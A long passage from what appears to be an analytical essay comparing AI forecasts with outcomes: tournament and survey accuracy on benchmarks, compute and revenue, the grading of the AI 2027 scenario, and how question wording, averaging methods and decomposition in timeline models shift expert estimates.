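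Forecasting platforms reduce this problem by fixing the criteria beforehand. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, ran a tournament on AI from December 2018 to December 2019 with the AI Index, a Stanford University project that tracks the field. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the average Brier score on the questions that had resolved as 0.146, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A score of 0.25 is easy to beat. If 18% of the events in a tournament happen, someone who knows only that figure and answers 18% to every question scores 0.148.

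An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in a later Metaculus tournament, which offered prize money, had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, bibliometric indicators and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Earlier work described in the analysis found that Metaculus forecasts about AI were better than chance but worse than the site's average for all subjects.

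Simple hit rates are even harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. This 48% hit rate can't be judged without knowing how likely the predicted events seemed at the time. It would be impressive if most had seemed unlikely, but poor if most had seemed nearly certain.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

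The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is now chief scientist, has compared experts and superforecasters more directly. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They worked in teams, wrote down their arguments, and had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores the answers.

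Four of the resolved questions concern AI's performance on difficult tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of reading comprehension questions about long texts. The fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

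| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought slower progress more likely, but the superforecasters were more confident of it. How much this should count against them depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the chance of all four would be 3 in 100,000 according to the superforecasters' probabilities and 2 in 1,000 according to the experts', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But language models improved quickly in general, which raised all four results. If the four outcomes could only happen together, the chance of all four would be at most that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters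 and 8.6% for the experts, which would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

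The forecasts about climate technology may partly explain why the experts' advantage on AI disappeared in the overall results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow. The experts' better forecasts on the AI benchmarks may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about one's own field, rather than knowledge of AI alone.

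Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but the median did not beat the trend rule.

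*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists thought the long-run risks, especially those from AI, were higher than the sceptics did, and that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. The sceptics might have had reason to reconsider if the people who foresaw progress on benchmarks had also been the most worried, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

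This null result is weak evidence, because scores from 38 questions contain a lot of luck. If luck accounts for 70% of the variation in scores, and real skill has a correlation of 0.2 with the belief that AI is dangerous, the observed correlation would be about 0.11, below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 people. The tournament may therefore have missed a tendency for skilled forecasters to favour one view of the risks. But the data do rule out a relationship strong enough for a modeller to confidently adopt the long-term views of the most accurate participants.

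### Spending and hardware prices

Participants in the tournament also forecast inputs to AI research, and their answers were later used as inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compared the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's own and with estimates Epoch AI had made by 2023.

The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of compute. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* cites an Epoch AI figure of $60 million for spending that had already happened. The median expert also forecast $60 million, which allowed for no growth over the remaining time. The median superforecaster expected a dollar to buy about 7 × 10^17 operations at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already about six times as high.

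Some of the hardware gap arose because the question asked about retail prices, and Cotra estimated that large companies pay two to three times less. Another part came from participants who, according to Hadshar, relied on outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that the cheapest compute in future would cost more than it already did. Organisers can fix this much more easily than misjudgements about how fast prices fall, by printing the latest price next to the question.

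Cotra, who had studied these inputs for months, did better on hardware. Her estimate for 2025, about 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar, was also too low, but only slightly. She also forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, though in 2022 she came to think this less likely. The figure was more than ten times Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the largest run up to then, but Hadshar's comparison came too early to show whether the forecast was wrong.

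We can learn little about AI specialists from these results. Too few of them answered the questions on inputs to be analysed separately, so the "experts" here include people who study biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media for a survey forecasting AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, though a few had strong forecasting records. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI graded the respondents' answers.

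Five questions asked respondents to forecast the best score on a benchmark by the end of the year. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so the starting scores below include o3 where it had a result. The last column compares the actual gain with the gain the median respondent expected.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
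| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

Epoch AI considers the median forecast accurate for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and much too low for Cybench. The SWE-bench forecast was only seven percentage points too high, but it looks worse when measured by gains. The score had only 28 points left to rise, and respondents expected almost 1.8 times the actual gain. Some of them had argued that scores climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, and that companies train specifically for SWE-bench. For Cybench, many failed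 to extend the existing trend or thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecast was excellent partly because errors cancelled out. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. The starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the final result came from Epoch AI's, where o3 scored about 18.7%. Other benchmarks changed during the year. A July update altered most of OSWorld's tasks, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven problems.

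Respondents did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes the error mostly to the companies' extraordinary growth, but about half of it came from an outdated figure in the survey. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, when the correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Starting from $4.7 billion, a forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue actually grew 4.75-fold. The outdated starting figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36 and the underestimated growth by a factor of 1.40, which together account for the whole 1.9-fold error.

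Respondents overestimated public concern by more. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was 0.625%.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and abolished a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each. Respondents had to predict how OpenAI would apply its own rules as well as what its models would be capable of, so the poor score may not be due only to misjudging capabilities.

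Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges would contain it. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Over all seven numerical questions, it was roughly three-quarters of some 900 ranges. This is only limited evidence of good calibration, because the ranges cover just seven outcomes and one surprise can make many respondents miss at once, as happened when revenue grew unusually fast. A different year with two such surprises could have made the same respondents look badly overconfident.

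Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but their forecasts were not significantly more or less accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult can expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect human-level AI to take decades. Such a person could forecast every score correctly and still disagree with the AI Futures Project about what matters for its model.

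### Forecasts that events overtook within weeks

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public about many of the same subjects. Most of its questions are still open, but on two of them, AI reached within weeks about the level that the median expert had expected much later.

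In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

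A commenter on the institute's post gave the small size of the hard set as a reason for caution. It contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and the forecast of 14% means about two. When the panel was asked, four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two more, bringing the total to five.

The question also uses the highest score ever recorded, which makes a given threshold much easier to reach on a small test. A model that can solve a typical hard problem 20% of the time has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15 (33%). The benchmark's problem set changes over time. If ten such models each attempt a fresh set, the chance that at least one reaches 33% is 83%, even though none has an underlying success rate above 20%. The experts were probably too pessimistic about AI's ability, but they may also have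 forgotten to allow for repeated attempts.

The other question concerned METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast its value at the end of that year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo used in early 2026, the trend would pass the experts' median 16 days later.

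The experts' longer forecast fits poorly with their shorter one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's original trend. But the median expert didn't expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies that each doubling would then take about three years. The median superforecaster said 2028. Something like a shortage of compute could cause a sharp slowdown, but it may be more likely that people answer "how high by December?" by extending a trend and "in what year?" by giving a year that feels reasonable.

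The superforecasters' earlier date also reverses the pattern from the 2022 tournament, in which they were the more sceptical group, possibly because superforecasters revise their views more readily after a wrong forecast. A modeller who decided in 2025 to correct for their scepticism about AI would have done so just as they were becoming less sceptical.

### The pace of AI 2027

A scenario offers a different sort of test because it predicts a whole sequence of events. *AI 2027* described progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares its first months with what happened. It calculates a pace multiplier for each quantity, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. AI Futures Project puts the overall multiplier at roughly 0.65 and considers most of the scenario's qualitative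 predictions on pace.

Whether the scenario looks slightly or substantially too fast depends on how its predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, which grew mostly as predicted. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The authors averaged by category so that compute would not dominate, and got 0.58 to 0.66. They had good reason to, because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve.

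The accuracy of the individual predictions varies widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had predicted June. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents had also overestimated scores on this benchmark.

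Two of the grades show how much judgement can go into grading a forecast, even after the fact. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error. Whether that forecast succeeded depends on which of the two counts as the forecast. The uplift to AI software research is also behind pace, mainly because the authors have lowered their estimate of its early-2025 level. Nobody observed the uplift at either date, so the grade compares one estimate with another.

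If the pace stayed at 0.65, the scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. By November 2026, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, they had moved their forecasts sharply earlier again. The fairly precise pace they had estimated from nine months of data lasted less than a year.

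*AI 2027* contained numbers that its authors could grade quickly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known scenario, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, three were on track after two years, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade.

### Errors by kind of quantity

The errors in these records do not all go the same way, even for similar quantities:

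| Quantity | Forecasters and horizon | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Language and mathematics benchmarks | 2022 tournament, up to 3 years | Progress underestimated |
| Five research-related benchmarks | AI Digest survey, 1 year | Two about right, two underestimated, one overestimated |
| Cost of the largest training run | 2022 tournament, about 2 years | Underestimated |
| Operations per dollar of hardware | 2022 tournament, about 2 years | Underestimated |
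| Compute indicators | Metaculus tournament | Overestimated |
| Revenue of AI companies | AI Digest survey, 1 year | Underestimated by about half |
| Public concern about technology | AI Digest survey, 1 year | Overestimated about threefold |
| Overall pace of automation | *AI 2027* authors, under 1 year | Overestimated |

Some features of benchmarks make forecasters more likely to underestimate progress on them. The highest score can only rise, researchers usually write new benchmarks because current models do badly on the tasks, and companies then work to raise the scores. Forecasters who treat a benchmark as a fixed, neutral measure of difficulty will therefore tend to predict scores that are too low. Overestimates become more likely near the top of the scale, as on SWE-bench Verified, because the remaining problems may be unusually hard or have faulty tests.

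Much of the error in forecasts of spending, prices and revenue came from not knowing the current values. Companies keep some of these figures secret and publish others months late, so forecasters in a fast-growing market start from numbers that are already too low. This can't explain why Metaculus forecasters overestimated compute, but they answered different questions in a different period.

Automation scenarios also require forecasters to estimate how much the abilities AI shows in tests speed up real work. *AI 2027* was fairly accurate about compute and revenue, but its largest errors included how these relate to research. Its forecasters also belong to a community that expects rapid progress, whereas many participants in the 2022 tournament did not. With so few groups of forecasters, it is hard to tell how much their accuracy depended on the question and how much on who answered it.

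Modellers therefore shouldn't multiply every expert estimate by some factor to correct for "underestimating AI". That would have improved the tournament's benchmark forecasts and the revenue forecasts, but it would have made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and the pace of progress predicted in *AI 2027* less accurate.

### From accurate forecasts to causal estimates

A long list of resolved questions may contain little information if the same few events decided most of them. Correlated errors make the list weaker evidence, just as they do for the agreement among the AI Futures Model's three anchors. If a group underestimates ten benchmarks and any two of its errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten misses provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent tests. The true correlation is unknown, but the benchmarks in these surveys clearly share causes. For example, a better training method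 can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within months. Ten misses in one year are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than one miss a year for ten years.

The short horizons are another limitation. A small error in a growth rate matters little over a year but compounds over a decade. If the time horizon doubles every five months and a forecaster believes it doubles every seven, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and by a factor of 116 after ten. Long forecasts also depend on things that seldom change within a year, such as a shortage of electricity or the arrival of AI that can do research by itself. A forecaster could be excellent at extending current trends but have no special ability to predict when they will break. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, which will test eight-year forecasts for the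 first time. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Causal models need experts to judge what causes progress, and a good forecasting record doesn't show that they can, because it's possible to forecast an outcome without knowing what caused it. A trend line contains no causal claim, yet in the 2022 tournament it did at least as well as the individual participants. The two modellers from the minimal model, whose estimates of the elasticity of labour differ by a factor of four, would have identical forecasting records for as long as labour and compute grew together.

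Their forecasts would differ only for a company that gained research labour without gaining experiment compute. Forecasters could build a track record on causal links by predicting what would happen at such a company, given a specified change in inputs. METR's first trial came close to this for uplift, since random assignment meant that people were forecasting a causal effect, and they got its direction wrong. Such a test is much harder to arrange for elasticities, because a conditional question resolves only if the condition occurs, and companies rarely increase one input tenfold while holding the other constant.

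## How wording, decomposition and aggregation change the answers

Most numbers in a causal model will never be checked against an outcome, but researchers don't need outcomes to test whether experts' answers are consistent. Two wordings of the same question should produce the same date, and a forecast built up from its parts should match a forecast of the whole. These tests can show that an answer depends on how the question was asked, but not that the answer is right.

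### One event, several dates

AI Impacts has built tests of this kind into its surveys. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), randomly split respondents into two groups. Half gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both questions. But for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% point was 34 years away among respondents asked for probabilities and 17 years away among those asked for years.

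Nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate answer, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Their combined forecast puts the 50% point in 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Changing the wording moved the date by more than those 13 years, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in the year between the surveys.

The survey also asked some people about occupations instead of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, yet the combined forecast for automating all occupations was 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median raw answers, which show that the gap was there before anyone processed the data:

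| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, which exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who got the occupations question had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have counted the time employers take to adopt new technology, although the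 question told them not to. AI Impacts could test the effect of these job examples by showing them to a random half of respondents before the tasks question.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*) and published the results in September 2026. The 50% point was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Both had moved earlier, by 5 and 18 years respectively, but were still 56 years apart. The dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

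A modeller who checks a result against these surveys can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which question they use. A model that predicts full automation in 2060 is 13 years later than the 2023 answer about tasks and 56 years earlier than the answer about occupations. Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording stayed nearly the same while both dates moved earlier. The 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

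Wording can also change what quantity experts estimate. One question asked the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel to predict what share of panellists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. The average expert expected 23% to say that the world in 2030 most resembled the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario and corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of a panel to call it rapid, so it would be a mistake to enter 0.23 into a model as the probability of rapid progress.

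### Asking what drives progress

In the 2023 survey, respondents also answered AI Impacts' question about how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one input, such as researcher effort or the fall in the cost of computation. In principle, the answers yield elasticities. If halving an input slows progress by a fraction r, the elasticity is −log₂(1 − r), so a 30% slowdown implies an elasticity of about 0.51.

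Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. The formula turns those answers into elasticities of zero and infinity. An average that includes them is of little use for estimating any parameter. It would be better to drop the extreme answers, and better still to ask the people who gave them what they meant.

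Respondents thought on average that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. The wording might account for some of this ranking. If the price of computation fell tenfold over the decade, halving that fall on a logarithmic scale would leave a 3.2-fold fall, and by the end a budget would buy less than a third of the compute it actually bought. Halving researcher effort is a smaller cut. If both inputs had an elasticity of 0.4, research would end up 37% slower with the more expensive compute and 24% slower with half the researchers, so a respondent who thought the two inputs equally important would rank compute first.

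The inputs also overlap because funding pays for researchers and chips, so a modeller can't add their effects together. Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey of research managers that would avoid both problems by varying only labour and compute, both by the same factor.

### From many answers to one curve

To get a single forecast, AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each respondent's three points and then averages the curves. It uses the gamma distribution, which has only two parameters and so can't always pass through all three points. Some of the fits are bad, and Adamczewski shows one that gives a 99.98% chance within 150 years where the respondent gave 90%. He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, but the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

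The method of averaging matters far more. Take two invented experts. Ana thinks the chance that AI has reached some milestone rises in a straight line from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2040. Ben thinks it rises from zero in 2040 to 100% in 2150. An analyst can average their probabilities for each year or their dates for each probability:

| Chance that AI has reached the milestone | Ana | Ben | Average of dates | Date from averaged probabilities |
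|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2031 | 2051 | 2041 | 2032 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2095 | 2065 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2039 | 2139 | 2089 | 2128 |

Ana is certain the event will happen by 2040 and Ben gives that no chance, so their average probability is 50%. Averaging their dates instead puts the 50% point in 2065. It also cuts the span between the 10% and 90% dates from 96 years to 48, which makes the combined forecast more confident than their disagreement justifies.

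In a model that runs thousands of simulations, averaging Ana's and Ben's probabilities amounts to picking one of them at random for each run and drawing a value from that person's curve. If the model needs several parameters, each run should take all of them from the same person. Otherwise some runs will combine Ana's threshold with Ben's growth rate, and neither of them may think that combination plausible.

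Averaging the dates people actually gave produces unusable results, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The median respondent put a 50% chance of automating every task 20 years away, but the mean answer was 1,310 years. For automating every occupation, the mean was about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities avoids this problem but gives a lot of influence to a minority who give high probabilities. In the 2023 results, the combined forecast reaches a 10% chance of automating every occupation by 2037, 14 years after the survey. The median respondent put that point 40 or 50 years away, depending on the wording. The early date comes mostly from people who think automation is likely soon, and the average doesn't show how few they are.

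Very small probabilities cause the opposite problem. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast in the second pair is a tenth of that in the first. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 3.2% and 1.0%. The difference matters when pooling guesses about unlikely outcomes, such as a runaway acceleration next year. But this method treats extreme answers as accurate, and it fails if anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

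Adamczewski uses the median, which produces the same curve whether he applies it to dates or probabilities, but he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. He also pools the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight, partly because readers otherwise pick one. Of seven works he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks. AI Impacts had admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its own headline date "biasedly" left out the occupations question. Adamczewski's pooled curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

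Pooling the two questions stops people from choosing the date they like, but the pooled date, 2073, isn't an answer to either question. Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year. His curve also shows the spread of answers, with the middle half of respondents giving between a 1% and 60% chance of automation by 2048. The narrow band around AI Impacts' published curve instead shows how precisely the survey measures average opinion, so it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as ever. A modeller who used that band as the uncertainty of a parameter would be badly overconfident.

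Respondents' probabilities that AI will be able to automate every occupation by 2080 or 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. An average describes neither cluster, so it would be better to run a model once for each than to run it on 50%.

### Tournament forecasts inside two models

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts, estimating each part and calculating the overall answer from those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a comparison between this method and asking the question directly. Participants forecast several quantities that timeline models use as inputs, and a final survey asked them about "transformative AI", defined as growth that takes world output in some year more than 15% above its previous record.

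Hadshar entered the forecasts into Epoch AI's 2023 model, called the Direct Approach. The remaining inputs stayed at Epoch's values.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Yearly growth of spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
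| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070, asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Both groups expected much slower growth in the inputs than Epoch did. Spending that grows by 11% a year rises less than threefold in a decade, while at 34% it rises almost nineteenfold. The superforecasters' nominal 90% range for algorithmic progress lies entirely below Epoch's 80% range. The superforecasters' range runs from the median of their 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles, so it leaves out most of the disagreement among individuals. Part of the difference from Epoch comes from the question, which was about the efficiency of image classification. That efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, so simply extending the trend would have given a forecast near the bottom of Epoch's range.

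Even with these cautious inputs, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2070 was above 50%. When asked for the probability directly, superforecasters gave an answer one-fourteenth of that. Expressed as odds, the model's answer was 29 times the direct answer for superforecasters and about 10 times for experts.

Hadshar made a similar comparison between the superforecasters' inputs and those in Cotra's biological anchors model, and found a smaller gap in the same direction. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, where Cotra assumed 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, where she again assumed 2.5. They were more optimistic about algorithms, expecting the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5, though again their question was only about image classification. With their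 inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI moves to about 2090, and the probability by 2070 is about 35%. Cotra's own median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022.

The superforecasters' views thus give 53%, 35% or 3.75%, depending on how the estimate is obtained. The tournament did not ask how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so both models used their own figure. Hadshar warns that the participants would probably not have accepted Cotra's assumptions.

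### Incoherence, obstacles and definitions

One explanation is that the forecasters' beliefs are inconsistent. The experts' median probability was 16% for transformative AI by 2070, but only 10% for world output growing by more than 15% in any year by 2100. The survey defines these as the same event, and the later deadline can only make it more likely. If the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves, because the median could not have been lower for 2100 if everyone had given that deadline at least as high a probability.

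The superforecasters' medians were also in the wrong order, 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, but the difference is tiny. The experts had given the 2100 question more thought during the tournament, when the median among those who later took the survey was 16.9%. Their 10% may have been a hasty answer at the end of a long project.

These inconsistencies are too small to explain a gap between 3.75% and 53%. The steps that the models omit are a better explanation for most of it. Cotra's model gives the probability that a developer can afford the computation. Someone must still build the system, and the economy must then grow at a rate it has never approached. The superforecasters may have expected delays at both steps.

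Their answers to another question allow a rough reconstruction. They gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or would transform the world to a similar extent. Treat the steps as a chain, in which the compute is affordable, the AI exists, and growth exceeds 15%:

| Step | Probability by 2070 | Implied probability, given the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is affordable (Cotra's model) | 35% | – |
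| AI can replace human labour | 13% | 37% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year | 3.75% | 29% |

Neither conditional probability is absurd, so a superforecaster could hold all three views without contradiction, even after accepting the model's estimate of the compute. If the top line is the Direct Approach's 53%, the next step falls to 25%. These are medians from different questions, so the chain doesn't represent any actual person's views, but it shows that the gap can exist without anyone being irrational.

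The probability also depends heavily on how the outcome is defined. Moving along the chain from "AI can replace human labour" to "output grows by more than 15%" cuts it by a factor of 3.5. The growth figure is of little use to a modeller estimating when AI could take over research, because AI could do so years before the world economy responds, or without the economy ever growing that fast.

None of this shows whether the models or the direct answers are closer to the truth. The superforecasters' inputs for spending and hardware soon proved too low, and correcting them would raise the models' output and widen the gap with the direct answers. But Epoch, which built the model, said that its default settings extrapolated past trends and did not represent its staff's overall views, so it wouldn't be reasonable to expect superforecasters to accept the model's conclusion.

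Rather than average 53% and 3.75%, the modeller should ask forecasters about the steps missing from the model, such as how likely a developer who can afford the compute is to have a working system within ten years. If they say 25%, the model needs another step. If they say 90%, they have contradicted their direct answer and can reconsider one of the two.

### Who answers, and who still disagrees

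All these results also depend on who takes part. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people (about 10%) responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate biases a survey only if people with different views respond at different rates, but a small difference in rates can be enough. Suppose 40% of researchers expect machines to do every task by 2042 and the other 60% expect it later. If 12.5% of the first group and 8.3% of the second respond, the overall response rate is 10% and half of the respondents expect it by 2042. The survey median is then 2042, although the true median is later, and sending more invitations wouldn't correct the error if the two response rates stayed the same.

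AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could compare had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits like seniority or field, but nobody can compare respondents' opinions about AI with those of people who didn't answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have had an alarmist bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics in general that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

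The likely biases in the dates point in different directions, and a modeller can't assume that they cancel out. Sarma and colleagues note that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the dates too early. But the organisers of the 2024 survey think it under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. These staff tend to expect faster progress, so having too few of them would make the dates too late.

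Expectations of AI can differ greatly between groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

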